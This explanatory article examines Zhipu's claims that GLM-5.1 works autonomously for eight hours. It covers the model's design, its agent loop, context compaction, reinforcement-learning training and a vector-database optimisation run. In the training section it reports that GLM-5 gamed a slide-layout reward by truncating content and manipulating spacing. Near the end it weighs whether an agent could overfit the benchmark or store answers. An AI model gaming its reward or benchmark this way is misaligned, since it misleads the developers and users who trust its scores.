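# GLM-5.1's eight-hour autonomous work and its self-revising strategy loop

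## What Zhipu announced in April 2026

GLM-5.1 is a large language model from Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that operates internationally as Z.ai. Zhipu released it on 7 April 2026 for long unattended work, mainly programming. A user sets one task and returns about eight hours later to a result that the model has tested and revised. Zhipu also said that the model changes its approach when progress stalls, whereas earlier models kept repeating what had worked at the start.

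Zhipu is based in Beijing and grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Group, a computer science group at Tsinghua University, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). It listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in early 2026. Its model family is called GLM. Zhipu released GLM-5 on 11 February 2026 and GLM-5.1 eight weeks later, and has since moved on to GLM-5.2 and other products.

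### The model itself

Zhipu released the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, on the hosting sites Hugging Face and ModelScope. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software with very few conditions. Such a model is usually called open-weight, though Zhipu calls it "open-source". In *GLM-5.1*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported that the files total 1.51 terabytes. That is far too large to run on an ordinary computer, so the practical alternative is to pay Zhipu or another host for access.

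GLM-5.1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers have 256 parallel sub-networks, called experts. For each token (a word or part of one), the model uses eight of these plus one that is always on, so about 40 billion parameters are active per token.

The total parameter count is much larger, and sources disagree about it. Zhipu gives 744 billion, while Willison and VentureBeat's *Is China picking back up the open source AI baton?* give 754 billion. The research firm SemiAnalysis traced the higher number to the published files, which hold 753,864,139,008 parameters. The gap very probably comes from one extra layer, which drafts tokens ahead of time so that the main model can produce text faster. In the sibling model GLM-5.2, that layer takes up about 19.9 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, according to the Hugging Face page *GLM-5.2 NVFP4 + MTP (NEXTN)*. That is just under 10 billion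 parameters, and subtracting them from 753.9 billion leaves almost exactly 744 billion.

*GLM-5* (Zeng, Lv, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the technical report that Zhipu cites for both models, conflicts with this explanation. It states that its parameter count includes the drafting layer and omits the word embeddings and the output layer. By the dimensions it lists, that omission would remove only about 1.9 billion parameters, so the arithmetic still favours the extra layer. The answer does not affect how the model behaves.

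GLM-5.1 has the same size and design as its predecessor, GLM-5. SemiAnalysis compared the two models' configuration files and found them identical except for one field that records a software version. If GLM-5.1 holds up better in long runs, the cause must be further training or the software around the model.

### Agents, tool calls and plateaus

Suppose a company asks a language model to speed up a program that looks for duplicate customer records and takes 60 seconds to run. In an ordinary chat, the model would write a new version and stop. As an *agent*, it works in repeated steps, using tools to open the file, edit a function and then time a run of the program. Each of these actions is a *tool call*. A few tool calls make up one *iteration*, a full cycle of changing the work, testing it and reading the result. Say the first iteration cuts the time to 48 seconds.

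To do this, the model needs a *harness*, the software that carries out each command, returns the output, manages the history and decides when the run ends. GLM-5.1 works with Anthropic's Claude Code, a well-known harness. The harness also has to work within the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can take into account at once, which is 202,752 tokens for GLM-5.1. Zhipu describes single runs with thousands of tool calls. If each call added only 200 tokens, 5,000 calls would fill the window nearly five times. Older material therefore has to be dropped or condensed, and an agent that loses its record of failed attempts may repeat them.

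In the duplicate-records example, the agent now adjusts batch sizes and memory settings, and the run time falls from 43 seconds to 41, 40.6 and then 40.5. This is a *plateau*, where further iterations bring little or no gain. The program still compares every record with every other record, and no setting will change that. If the agent sorts the records first and compares only neighbours, the time might fall to two seconds. Switching methods like this, rather than tuning the current one, is a *structural change*. Zhipu essentially claims that GLM-5.1 makes structural changes unprompted, several times in one run and hours after the start. A task that needs hundreds or thousands of dependent steps of this sort is called a *long-horizon task*.

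### From three minutes to eight hours

Zhipu opened its launch statement, *GLM-5.1 Open Source*, by describing a progression from "3-minute Vibe Coding" to "30-minute Agentic Engineering" and now to an 8-hour model for long-horizon tasks.

The first two labels go back to the GLM-5 release in February. Zeng and colleagues subtitled their report "from Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering" and defined both terms. In vibe coding, a person asks a model for code, one prompt at a time. In agentic engineering, agents do the whole job of planning, writing and repeatedly revising the program. An earlier paper from outside the company, *Vibe Coding vs. Agentic Coding* (2025), makes nearly the same distinction but emphasizes testing more. In that paper, a vibe coder describes the program in ordinary language and tests the output by hand, while a coding agent acts inside an execution environment and runs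 the tests itself.

These definitions are based on who does the work and don't include durations. The 3-minute and 30-minute figures come from the April statement, where Zhipu gives no measurements to support them. The first is probably the typical time between prompts, and the second the typical time an agent takes to finish a bounded job.

Unlike earlier steps, the eight-hour stage extends how long the agent works without changing the division of labour, since the agent already did the planning, coding and testing at the agentic engineering stage. Zhipu describes the agent's long-horizon work as a closed loop of experiment, analysis and optimisation. The agent runs benchmarks, finds the bottleneck, revises the plan and tests again, whereas an older model would have handed over its first version and waited for feedback.

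Zeng and colleagues wrote in February that coding agents could already work autonomously for hours, and Zhipu advertised GLM-5 too as a model for long-horizon tasks. The researchers tested GLM-5 on chains of dependent tasks drawn from the change histories of real software projects, with the agent starting each task from the code it had left in the previous one. GLM-5 solved 52.3% of the tasks, up from 43.0% for its predecessor GLM-4.7, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 61.6%. The researchers attributed the gap to errors that compound along the chain, since a poor edit in one task can silently break the tests in a later one. They said they were still working on long-horizon self-correction. GLM-5.1 is the next model Zhipu presented as progress on that problem.

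### The plateau claim

Zhipu's central claim in the release is that GLM-5.1 revisits its reasoning, revises its strategy and keeps improving its results over hundreds of rounds and thousands of tool calls. On its repository page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, the company writes that earlier models, including GLM-5, "exhaust their repertoire early", making quick gains with familiar techniques and then plateauing even when given more time.

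Zhipu ends that passage with the sentence "The longer it runs, the better the result." Taken literally, this means that GLM-5.1 never plateaus. The company makes a more modest claim in *GLM-5.1 Open Source*, where it reports that GLM-5.1 kept improving for longer than GLM-5 within the same time window and describes the goal as a longer stretch of effective optimisation. A later plateau is much more plausible than no plateau, and an experiment can test for it.

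Zhipu also said that GLM-5.1 still needs to leave dead ends sooner, stay consistent after thousands of tool calls, and reliably judge its own work when no number measures quality. The company called the model a "first step", according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy*.

Zhipu has presented eight hours as both a minimum and a maximum. In its launch statement, Zhipu said GLM-5.1 can work on a single task for "over 8 hours". Elsewhere Zhipu said "up to" eight hours, and VentureBeat used that wording. VentureBeat also quoted a Z.ai leader, Lou, who said agents could do about 20 steps at the end of 2025 and GLM-5.1 could do 1,700.

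Zhipu also varies its claim about what makes GLM-5.1 unique. In one place it calls GLM-5.1 the first Chinese model capable of eight hours of sustained work, and in the launch statement it calls it the only open-source model that can do this. A rival open-weight model from any country with the same ability would refute the second claim, but the first would be false only if another Chinese model had done it earlier.

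Zhipu cites the evaluation criteria of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, for the "only open-source model" version of its claim. But METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, is the length of task at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts. That length is how long the task takes a skilled human, not how long the model runs. Zhipu therefore conflates running for eight hours with completing a task that would take a skilled human eight hours.

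### Three claims inside one number

"Eight hours of autonomous work" can mean at least three things, and a model could manage any one without the others.

Eight-hour autonomous work can mean that the agent is still issuing tool calls late in the session and has neither crashed nor reported that it is finished. A timestamped log is enough to establish this. It is the least interesting of the claims, because a harness that restarts the model whenever it stops could keep a fairly weak model running for eight hours. Zhipu more or less concedes this in *GLM-5.1 Open Source*, writing, "Running the model for eight hours is not difficult." The company says the hard part is keeping the work effective in the eighth hour.

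That is a claim about improvement. If the agent in the example reaches two seconds within the first hour and stays there, it has improved for only one of its eight hours. Checking for improvement requires measuring a score repeatedly during the run, with some assurance that a better score means a better program. Crediting the model in particular also requires comparing it with other models under the same budget. Otherwise, a long upward curve may only show that the task left a lot of room for improvement.

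Zhipu also equates one eight-hour run with a week's work for a team of four developers. At 40 hours a week each, that would be 160 hours of labour, twenty times the run time, and the company does not explain how it arrived at the comparison. The agent's run time doesn't show how long the work would take a person. An agent may finish in twenty minutes what takes a programmer a day, or spend a whole night on something a programmer would finish in a morning. Supporting the comparison requires knowing how long skilled people take over the same task and checking that the agent actually finished it.

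Zhipu also published ordinary benchmark scores with the release. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing difficult bugs in real code repositories, it reported 58.4 for GLM-5.1 and 57.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The benchmark does not measure how long a model can usefully run.

Zhipu presented three demonstrations of the long runs: speeding up a vector database (a program that finds similar items in a large collection), rewriting machine-learning code to run faster on graphics chips, and building a Linux-style desktop as a web application. The company conducted all three itself, and The Decoder pointed out that no independent evaluations existed at launch.

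## How the loop works and how the model was trained for it

The dozen lines below show the cycle of experiment, analysis and optimisation that Zhipu describes. Each line starts with the part of the system responsible for it.

```
HARNESS  load the task, the tools and the starting code
MODEL    write a plan
HARNESS  repeat until time runs out or the model submits:
MODEL        edit the code
HARNESS      build it, run the tests, return the logs
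MODEL        read the logs and find the bottleneck
MODEL        if the result is valid and the best so far: save a copy
MODEL        if recent gains are still worthwhile: plan more tuning
MODEL        otherwise: plan a different method
MODEL        write down what was tried, the score and the reason
HARNESS      if the history nearly fills the window: condense it
```

Suppose the program that looks for duplicate customer records has 100,000 records to check. Comparing every record with every other takes about 5 billion comparisons. The agent plans a faster comparison function, edits the code and issues the commands to build and test it, which the harness executes. The test file contains known duplicates, so the agent learns whether the answers are still right as well as how long the run took. If the log shows that comparisons take 95% of the time, the agent can tune the program by making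 each comparison faster, or change its structure so that it makes far fewer comparisons. For example, sorting the records and comparing each with its ten nearest neighbours takes only about a million comparisons.

A real harness contains very little of this, and nothing forces the model to save its best version, keep notes or try another method. The lines marked MODEL describe habits that a model may lack, and Zhipu claims GLM-5.1 has them.

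A developer can also move some of these lines into the harness, for example by saving the best version automatically or sending a message after ten iterations without a gain. The Decoder reported that in Zhipu's desktop demonstration, GLM-5.1 reviewed its own output in a loop. The harness may therefore have prompted the model to look again, and may account for some of its persistence.

### Why a search gets stuck

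Suppose an agent has tuned method A to its maximum score of 100 points. Method B could reach 300, but its first version scores only 60. If the agent keeps only changes that raise the score, it will always reject B and return to A. The tuned version of A is a local optimum, meaning that every small change makes the result worse, although a much better solution exists further away.

To switch methods at the right time, the agent has to notice that its gains have flattened. Say a new method has a one in ten chance of being as good as B, and finding out takes seven iterations (with scores of 60, 100, 140 and so on up to 300). The expected gain is a tenth of the 200 points between A and B, which is 20 points, or just under 3 per iteration. Switching is a mistake while tuning A still brings 10 points an iteration, but clearly better once tuning brings only half a point. To make this judgment, the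 agent needs a record of recent scores.

The model also has to come up with B. Logs show where the time goes but rarely point to a better algorithm, so the idea usually has to come from the model's own knowledge. The early plateaus that Zhipu reports for older models could mean that those models never came up with B, or tried it and dropped it at 60. Both failures would produce the same progress curve, but they need different remedies.

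Finally, the agent has to keep working on B while B is still worse than A. In this example, B matches A after one more iteration and beats it after two. A harder switch might take twenty. The saved copy of A limits the risk, since the agent can always go back to it.

A structural change may also make the program temporarily less accurate. The sorted version of the duplicate finder would fail to match "Catherine" with "Katherine" because they end up far apart in the list, so the agent would have to add a second pass sorted by telephone number. Zhipu reports similar dips in accuracy after structural changes in its vector database run.

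Too much tolerance is also a problem. An agent that abandons each method after a disappointing first score will keep scoring 60s and never tune anything. Most iterations in a good run should be tuning. The news article *GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks* reports that GLM-5.1 changes its approach "hundreds of times", which is plausible for small revisions but not for structural changes.

### Thirty-three tokens per tool call

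Keeping a record of scores and failed methods gets harder as a run grows. Zhipu's vector database run took about 6,000 tool calls, so a context window of 200,000 tokens has room for about 33 tokens per call, or roughly 25 words. Many error messages are longer than that. If a call and its output averaged 1,000 tokens, the run would produce 6 million tokens, thirty times what the window holds.

The useful part of the window may be smaller still. In the technical report *GLM-5*, Zhipu's researchers observed that accuracy fell substantially in very long contexts, such as those over 100,000 tokens. A long run therefore has to discard its history, summarise it or store it in files.

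Zhipu tested discarding old tool results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard questions that an agent answers by searching the web. The harness kept the results of the five most recent rounds and replaced each older one with a note that it had been left out. It kept the model's earlier reasoning and actions. This raised GLM-5's score from 55.3% to 62.0%. Zhipu then added a second rule that deleted the entire tool-call history and started afresh whenever the context passed 32,000 tokens. With both rules, the score reached 75.9%. Part of that gain comes from the agent taking more steps, which the freed space allows.

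I would expect less from these rules in an optimisation run.

An agent can discard a web page once it has found the fact it was looking for, but old benchmark scores stay relevant until the run ends.

For coding, GLM-5 instead uses "preserved thinking", which keeps all the reasoning from earlier turns so the model doesn't have to work it out again. An agent may need to know three hours later why it rejected a method, but keeping that reasoning fills the context window sooner. The technical report gives no measurement of the feature's benefit.

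### What a summary can lose

Many harnesses summarise earlier work, a step usually called compaction. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version, which three of the researchers developed during internships at Z.ai. When fewer than 10,240 tokens of context remain, the harness prompts the model to summarise the goal, completed actions, important observations, unresolved errors, the current state and likely next steps. The agent then resumes with its original instructions, the summary and the last two turns in full.

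Other set-ups differ mainly in how much context they keep. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a model trained in the OpenClaw and Hermes harnesses, with the context shrunk to about 45% of a 128,000-token budget. *Li²SAO* (2026) used the OpenHands harness's built-in context compression for coding runs of up to 300 turns.

A summary that leaves out a file path, an error message or a failed command can ruin the work that follows. Li and colleagues measured this by keeping GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and changing only the model that wrote the summaries. On 200 bug-fixing tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 49.0% with the worst summariser, 50.5% when it wrote its own summaries and 55.5% with the best summariser. These runs averaged only about one summary each.

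Compaction is difficult because the summariser has to predict what the agent will need later. *Slipstream* (2026) presents a way to check that prediction. The agent continues with its full history while the summariser works in parallel, so the system can compare the summary with what the agent did next. This improved accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction.

An eight-hour run needs many more summaries. If each one shrinks a full 200,000-token window to 20,000 tokens, a run of 6 million tokens needs 33 of them. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a particular detail from the first hour, the chance that the detail survives all 33 is about 18% (0.95^33).

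Files avoid this repeated copying. The code is already on disk, and the agent can add a log with one line per iteration, recording the method, the score and why the agent kept or dropped it. At 50 tokens a line, 650 iterations take 32,500 tokens, which fits easily in the window. But the agent has to write useful entries and remember to read them, and the log may be worthless if a summary doesn't mention that it exists.

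Zhipu's launch post lists "context anxiety" among the remaining difficulties. The term usually means that a model rushes to finish as its context window fills up.

### How Zhipu trained GLM-5

GLM-5's training for long tasks began before it learned to act as an agent. According to *GLM-5*, Zhipu extended the context window in three stages, to 32,000, 128,000 and then 200,000 tokens. The first stage used 1 trillion tokens of text and the last used 50 billion. The later stages contained a larger share of long documents and synthetic records of agents at work.

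Zhipu then trained the model to imitate good examples, including long agent runs. When a run contained a mistake followed by a correction, the researchers left the mistake in but excluded it from the training signal, so the model learned to produce the correction without learning to make the mistake. This is the closest thing in the report to direct training in self-correction.

Zhipu then trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in higher-scoring attempts more likely. For agent tasks, Zhipu ran a group of attempts at each task and subtracted the group's average score from each attempt's score. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

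Agent attempts vary greatly in length. If seven take ten minutes and the eighth takes three hours, a system that waits for all eight leaves most of its chips idle for nearly three hours. Zhipu's training system, slime, avoids this by training *asynchronously*. One set of chips generates attempts continuously, while another updates the model whenever enough attempts have arrived and periodically sends back the new weights. A central scheduler handles more than 1,000 attempts at once.

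The drawback is that the model may change several times before a long attempt finishes. Training then adjusts the current model on the basis of choices that an older version made, which can make learning unstable. Zhipu's remedy is to compute a ratio for each token:

r = probability under the current model ÷ probability when the token was generated

A token counts only if r lies between 1 − ε₁ and 1 + ε₂, where the researchers choose ε₁ and ε₂. With ε₁ = 0.8 and ε₂ = 3.0, for example, r must lie between 0.2 and 4. A token whose probability has risen from 10% to 30% has a ratio of 3, so it counts. If the probability had risen to 50%, the ratio would be 5 and training would ignore the token.

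Zhipu also discards an attempt if the oldest model version involved is too far behind the current one. Long attempts tend to span the most versions, so they are the most likely to be discarded. The rule keeps training stable but makes it harder to learn from the long runs that GLM-5.1 is meant to be good at. Zhipu didn't publish the cut-off, so it is unclear whether an eight-hour attempt could have passed it.

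Some attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a crash of the isolated environment in which the agent works. Zhipu removes these attempts and, if more than half the group is valid, replaces them with repeats of valid ones. Otherwise it drops the group.

### What the training tasks rewarded

Zhipu built more than 10,000 software environments from real bug reports and code changes, covering thousands of projects and nine programming languages. Each has tests that fail before the code change and must pass after it, and tests that already passed and must still pass. Zhipu also added thousands of terminal tasks, some of them written by an agent from a web page. The agent ran a validation script on each task it wrote and revised the task until it passed.

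Such tasks teach a model to run tests, read the output and repair its work. They give it little reason to replace a working method with a better one, because a fix that passes the tests already earns full credit. A program six times faster than the original would score no higher than one three times faster, unless the tests measured speed.

A graded score would reward further improvement, but the model may also learn to exploit the scoring. Zhipu had this problem when it trained GLM-5 to make presentation slides and gave points for layout. The model learned to cut off overlong content and manipulate spacing to score well, and the researchers had to change the software that displayed and measured the slides.

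### Numbers that came later

The technical report presents the token limits as an aid to stability but includes no ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, July 2026) reports one on a much smaller model, with 30 billion parameters. The ordinary group method collapsed after about 160 training steps but stayed stable when the token limits were added.

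Hou and colleagues then replaced the groups with single attempts, so that no finished attempt had to wait for a slower one. This left no group average to compare each attempt against, so they trained a second model, called a critic, to estimate how well an attempt was likely to turn out. The untrained model solved 23.0% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 27.0% after training with the group method and token limits, and 29.8% after training with the single-attempt method.

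Li and colleagues applied single-attempt training to compaction. They gave the summaries the same final reward as the agent's other actions, so that a summary counted as good if the task succeeded. They tested this on GLM-4.5-Air, an older Zhipu model, with compaction switched on and at most three summaries per run:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified (200 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
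| No reinforcement learning | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Actions trained, summaries not | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| Actions and summaries trained | 66.4% | 26.2% |

Training the summaries mattered most on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The 1.9-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is within the variation between runs.

Skill in short runs may not carry over to long ones, as the researchers found with the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash. Ordinary reinforcement learning without compaction raised its SWE-bench score from 47.3% to 52.5%. With compaction switched on for the test, the trained model scored 48.2%, below the untrained model's 50.5% under the same conditions. GLM-4.5-Air did not show this reversal, so the effect depends on the model.

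### What is missing for GLM-5.1

Both July papers state that Zhipu used their methods for GLM-5.2, but neither mentions GLM-5.1. The token limits were already part of GLM-5's training, so GLM-5.1 probably had them too, but no published source shows that it used single-attempt training or trained summaries.

The technical report that Zhipu cites for the whole series dates from February, before GLM-5.1 came out. The repository page *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* describes only how GLM-5.1 behaves, and *GLM-5.1 Open Source* adds that training was meant to overcome the early plateau. Neither page describes the tasks, the rewards or the length of the training attempts, or reports an ablation, so the cause of the claimed improvement is undocumented.

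Zhipu may have added optimisation tasks with graded scores, trained on examples in which an agent changes method, or run the February procedure for longer. Its announcement *GLM-5.2* (2026) mentions expanded long-context training on performance optimisation, automated research and complex debugging. These resemble the tasks in the GLM-5.1 demonstrations, but the announcement describes the later model, which has a context window of 1 million tokens.

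For comparison, in *Marathoner*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) published a training recipe designed for long runs. They built tasks from 100,000 code changes, half of them with more than 1,000 new lines, and made harder tasks by joining five random ones. They first trained their model on successful runs by a stronger model, Kimi K3, then used reinforcement learning with a bonus for meaningful actions late in a run. The resulting agent can work for more than ten hours and make over 1,000 tool calls.

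Even this recipe doesn't specifically teach structural change. An agent can finish five unrelated tasks in a row without abandoning a method that works, so a long run may reflect persistence alone. Outsiders can't tell from the public weights whether Zhipu trained GLM-5.1 to persist, to change methods or to do both. They can run GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 in the same harness and compare their behaviour, but that would show only whether the extra training helped, not what it consisted of.

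## One long run on a vector database

The most detailed example of GLM-5.1 changing its method partway through a run comes from VectorDBBench, a programming challenge in which an agent builds a vector database and makes it as fast as possible. In Zhipu's run, the model made more than 6,000 tool calls over 655 iterations. Its final program was 6.9 times as fast as the first version it delivered.

### The task

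A vector is a list of numbers that describes an item, such as a photograph or a paragraph, so that similar items get similar lists. A vector database stores many vectors and finds the ones closest to a new vector, the query. The simplest method computes the distance from the query to every stored vector. This always finds the closest vectors but takes a long time, so most databases use faster methods that miss a few of them.

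*Queries per second* (QPS) is the number of searches the program completes each second. *Recall* is the share of the true nearest neighbours that it finds. If a user asks for the ten nearest vectors and the program returns nine of them, recall for that query is 90%. VectorDBBench ranks programs by QPS, but only if recall is at least 95%.

According to *How GLM-5.1 Ran 6,000+ Tool Calls* (2026), the software company Lushbinary's retelling of Zhipu's account, the agent starts with a code skeleton in the programming language Rust. The query interface exists, but the functions behind it are stubs that the agent has to fill in.

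Lushbinary names the dataset as SIFT-1M, a standard collection of a million vectors that describe small patches of images. Each SIFT vector has 128 numbers, according to Zilliz's *Ankündigung von VDBBench 1.0*. At four bytes per number, that makes 512 bytes, which matches the size that VentureBeat reports for the vectors in GLM-5.1's early versions. (Zilliz's VDBBench is a different thing with a confusingly similar name, a tool for comparing finished database products.)

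The standard rules give an agent 50 turns. Zhipu removed that limit and put the task inside an outer loop based on Claude Code. In each iteration, GLM-5.1 could make any number of tool calls before submitting a version for benchmarking, and it then decided what to try next. It averaged about nine calls per iteration.

### Six jumps

Zhipu counts six structural changes in the run. Lushbinary lists the speed after each one, and VentureBeat gives the iteration for two of them.

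| Change | QPS afterwards | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| First delivered version | 3,108 | – |
| Clustered search, half-precision vectors (iteration 90) | 6,400 | 2.06× |
| One thread per query | 10,400 | 1.63× |
| Coarse 8-bit scoring, then finer reranking (iteration 240) | 13,400 | 1.29× |
| Shorter candidate lists | 15,500 | 1.16× |
| Two-level routing | 18,400 | 1.19× |
| 8-bit routing and early pruning (final result) | 21,472 | 1.17× |

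The gains in the last column include any tuning between one change and the next.

**Clustered search.** The first version compared each query with the whole collection. At iteration 90, GLM-5.1 replaced this with an inverted file index (IVF), which sorts the vectors into clusters in advance and stores the centre of each. The program first compares a query with the centres, then searches only the clusters whose centres are closest. With 1,000 clusters of 1,000 vectors each, a program that searches 30 clusters computes 31,000 distances instead of a million.

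In the same step, the model switched to half precision, which stores each number in two bytes instead of four and cut each vector from 512 bytes to 256. The processor still computes the same number of distances, but it must first fetch each vector from memory, and in this kind of search the fetching often takes longer than the arithmetic. In the example, each query reads 30,000 vectors, which come to 15.4 megabytes at 512 bytes each. A machine that reads 200 gigabytes per second could then answer at most 13,000 queries per second. At 256 bytes per vector, the limit doubles to 26,000.

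Skipping most of the collection only doubled the speed, which is a surprisingly small gain. One reason may be that the starting version was already fairly good. Reading all 512 megabytes for each of 3,108 queries a second would require about 1.6 terabytes per second, more than most servers can read from memory. The starting version therefore probably compared each vector with several queries at once, kept much of the data in the processor's cache, or already skipped some of it.

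The program was splitting each query among several threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) while also handling several queries at once. Splitting makes sense when a query involves a million vectors, but with only a few tens of thousands, the time threads spend starting up and waiting for each other can cancel much of the benefit. GLM-5.1 next gave each query a single thread and ran many queries side by side, which raised the speed to 10,400 QPS. The thread overhead was probably another reason clustering had helped less than it could have until then.

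**Coarse scoring and reranking.** By iteration 240, the program was searching in two stages. It scored all candidates using numbers stored in one byte each to save space (quantisation), then rescored a short list of the best in half precision. At 128 bytes per vector, the first stage in the example reads 3.8 megabytes, and reranking 300 candidates adds less than 0.1 megabytes.

The second stage corrects errors from the first. The developers of the vector database Zvec (2026) explain that approximate distances can put candidates in the wrong order, and that using fewer bits lowers recall. SIFT-1M is unusually easy to compress without losing accuracy because its values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, each of which fits exactly in one byte. A program that used this fact might not have needed the reranking at all.

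**Shorter candidate lists.** GLM-5.1 then reduced how many candidates the first stage passed on. Zhipu counts this as a structural change, but Lushbinary describes it as tuning the candidate budgets. Five structural changes would be a fairer count, because this step left the method unchanged.

Once the search inside clusters is fast, choosing which clusters to search takes a noticeable share of the search time. GLM-5.1 addressed this with two-level routing, grouping the clusters into super-clusters and looking inside only the 33 most promising. For example, with 10,000 clusters split evenly into 100 super-clusters, ranking the super-clusters would take 100 comparisons and ranking the clusters inside the best 33 would take 3,300, compared with 10,000 without the extra level.

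**8-bit routing and early pruning.** Finally, the model stored the cluster centres in 8-bit form too and compared them using VNNI, processor instructions that multiply and add many small numbers at once. It then made the program skip unpromising clusters before reading the vectors inside them.

### How much the staircase shows

Zhipu calls this alternation of tuning and jumps a staircase pattern. The steps get smaller. The first 240 iterations multiplied the program's speed by 4.3, and the remaining 415 multiplied it by only 1.6. But a 60% gain that late in the run is good evidence that GLM-5.1 could still find useful changes after hundreds of iterations.

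In Zhipu's run, the shape of the curve is weaker evidence than what the model changed at each jump, since a graph of the best score so far can only stay flat or rise, whichever model is working. In *EdgeBench*, Zhu, Zhou, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran five models, including GLM-5.1, for 12 hours on each of 134 tasks. The curves for single tasks ranged from smooth gains to long plateaus and abrupt breakthroughs. In a run by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a physics task, only 27 of 224 submissions raised the best score by at least 0.1 points, and the researchers describe its progress as uneven jumps.

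After iteration 90, every reported change refined the clustered search. The main alternative, HNSW, links each vector to its neighbours in a graph and follows the links towards the query. Zhipu mentions HNSW as background knowledge for the task, but none of the six changes involved it. It is unclear from the accounts whether GLM-5.1 tried HNSW and rejected it. The run therefore contains one clear switch to a different kind of search, followed by several substantial redesigns within that kind.

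### Recall fell at each jump and recovered

Zhipu reports a brief drop in recall at each jump. Its chart uses red crosses to mark iterations where recall fell below 95%, and Lushbinary notes that the crosses cluster around the major changes.

Such drops are normal. In a clustered search, a true neighbour may lie just across the border in a cluster that the program doesn't search. Suppose searching 10 clusters finds 90% of the neighbours, 20 finds 94% and 30 finds 96%. If a first version searches 20 and fails the test, the obvious fix is to search 30, which is slower. With coarse scoring, the equivalent fix is to pass more candidates to the second stage. VentureBeat reports that GLM-5.1 diagnosed the failures and adjusted its parameters, but does not give the settings.

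In *GLM-5.1 Open Source*, Zhipu calls this a "break-fix" cycle and considers it a sign of effective optimisation. Lushbinary sees "genuine engineering judgment" in the model temporarily breaking the rule. A simpler explanation is that a new index starts with untuned settings, so it often misses the threshold whether or not the agent planned for that.

The recovery is more informative than the drop because it shows that the model kept working on a method after a failing result. This was a fairly easy case, though. The benchmark measures speed and recall separately, so a version with 14,000 QPS and 93% recall looks promising even though it fails. Staying with a method is harder when its first version is also slower.

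### Six times the score on 120 times the budget

Zhipu's two headline ratios use different baselines:

- 21,472 ÷ 3,108 = 6.9, compared with GLM-5.1's own first delivered version
- 21,472 ÷ 3,547 = 6.05, compared with the best result under the standard rules, by Claude Opus 4.6

The first ratio measures progress within the run, but it also depends on how good the first version was. If GLM-5.1's first version had reached only 1,000 QPS, the same final result would have been a 21-fold improvement.

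The second ratio is very little help in judging which model is better, because Opus 4.6 had 50 turns and GLM-5.1 made over 6,000 tool calls. If a turn is roughly one call, GLM-5.1 had about 120 times as many turns. The Decoder points out this difference. Opus's 3,547 QPS was only its score when its turns ran out, though VentureBeat describes it as a "performance ceiling" that Opus had reached.

At nine calls per iteration, 50 turns cover five or six iterations. GLM-5.1 made its first big jump at iteration 90, after roughly 800 calls. Opus was stopped after 50 turns, with a program 14% faster than GLM-5.1's first delivered version. These figures don't show what Opus would have done with another 750 calls.

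A fair test would put Opus 4.6 in the same unlimited loop. Alternatively, giving it 120 separate sessions of 50 turns and keeping the best result would show how much GLM-5.1 gained from building on its earlier work. Zhu and colleagues made a similar comparison with the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. One continuous 12-hour run scored 43.0 on average, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts scored 36.1. Since Opus 4.8 also benefits from a long continuous run, the 50-turn limit probably held Opus 4.6 back.

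### What is missing around the run

Lushbinary presents the experiment as a way to find out whether models were limited by the 50-turn budget or by running out of new approaches. For GLM-5.1, the limit was clearly the budget. But Zhipu makes the larger claim that earlier models plateau even with more time, and testing that requires running at least one of them in the same loop. None of the accounts reports a long run on this task by GLM-5, Opus or any other model, though Zhipu did compare models under an equal budget in its GPU test.

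The outer loop also makes it harder to tell how much of the persistence came from the model. Agents often stop well before their budget runs out. *Knowing is not enough; we must apply*, a series of experiments posted on the forum LessWrong, found that agents with larger budgets used more in total but a smaller share. One remedy was a harness that intercepted every final submission. In Zhipu's loop, a submission likewise led to another iteration instead of ending the run. This loop may therefore explain why the model was still working at iteration 600, but not why its changes still helped.

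Zhipu describes a single run and doesn't mention repeats. That matters because results on this kind of task vary a lot. One of the tasks in *EdgeBench* is also about the speed of approximate vector search, and each model attempted it three times with 12 hours per attempt. The scores run from 0 to 100 and can't be converted into QPS:

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
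| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.2 | 17.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 38.3 | 17.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.8 | 3.0 |

Three runs with scores of 21, 38 and 56 would produce GLM-5.1's average and spread. Publishing only the best of them would give a very different impression from publishing only the worst. With so few runs, the order of the middle three models could easily be chance. The gap between GLM-5.1 and Opus 4.8 is harder to attribute to chance, although Opus 4.8 is a later model and mostly ran with a larger context window. GLM-5.1 shows no sign of a sixfold advantage at equal time.

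Outsiders would also need the logs and the final program to check the run. Zhipu's launch statement links to the model's weights but offers neither of these. With the logs, outsiders could check whether the model chose each change by reading its benchmark results, as Zhipu says, and how many other ideas it tried. They could also run the program on new queries to see whether the speed holds up. After 655 rounds on one benchmark, an agent may have settled on values that just pass 95% on those queries. It could also have cheated more directly, for example by storing the answers. There is no evidence that GLM-5.1 did so, but VentureBeat mentions an audit for benchmark exploitation only for the GPU test.

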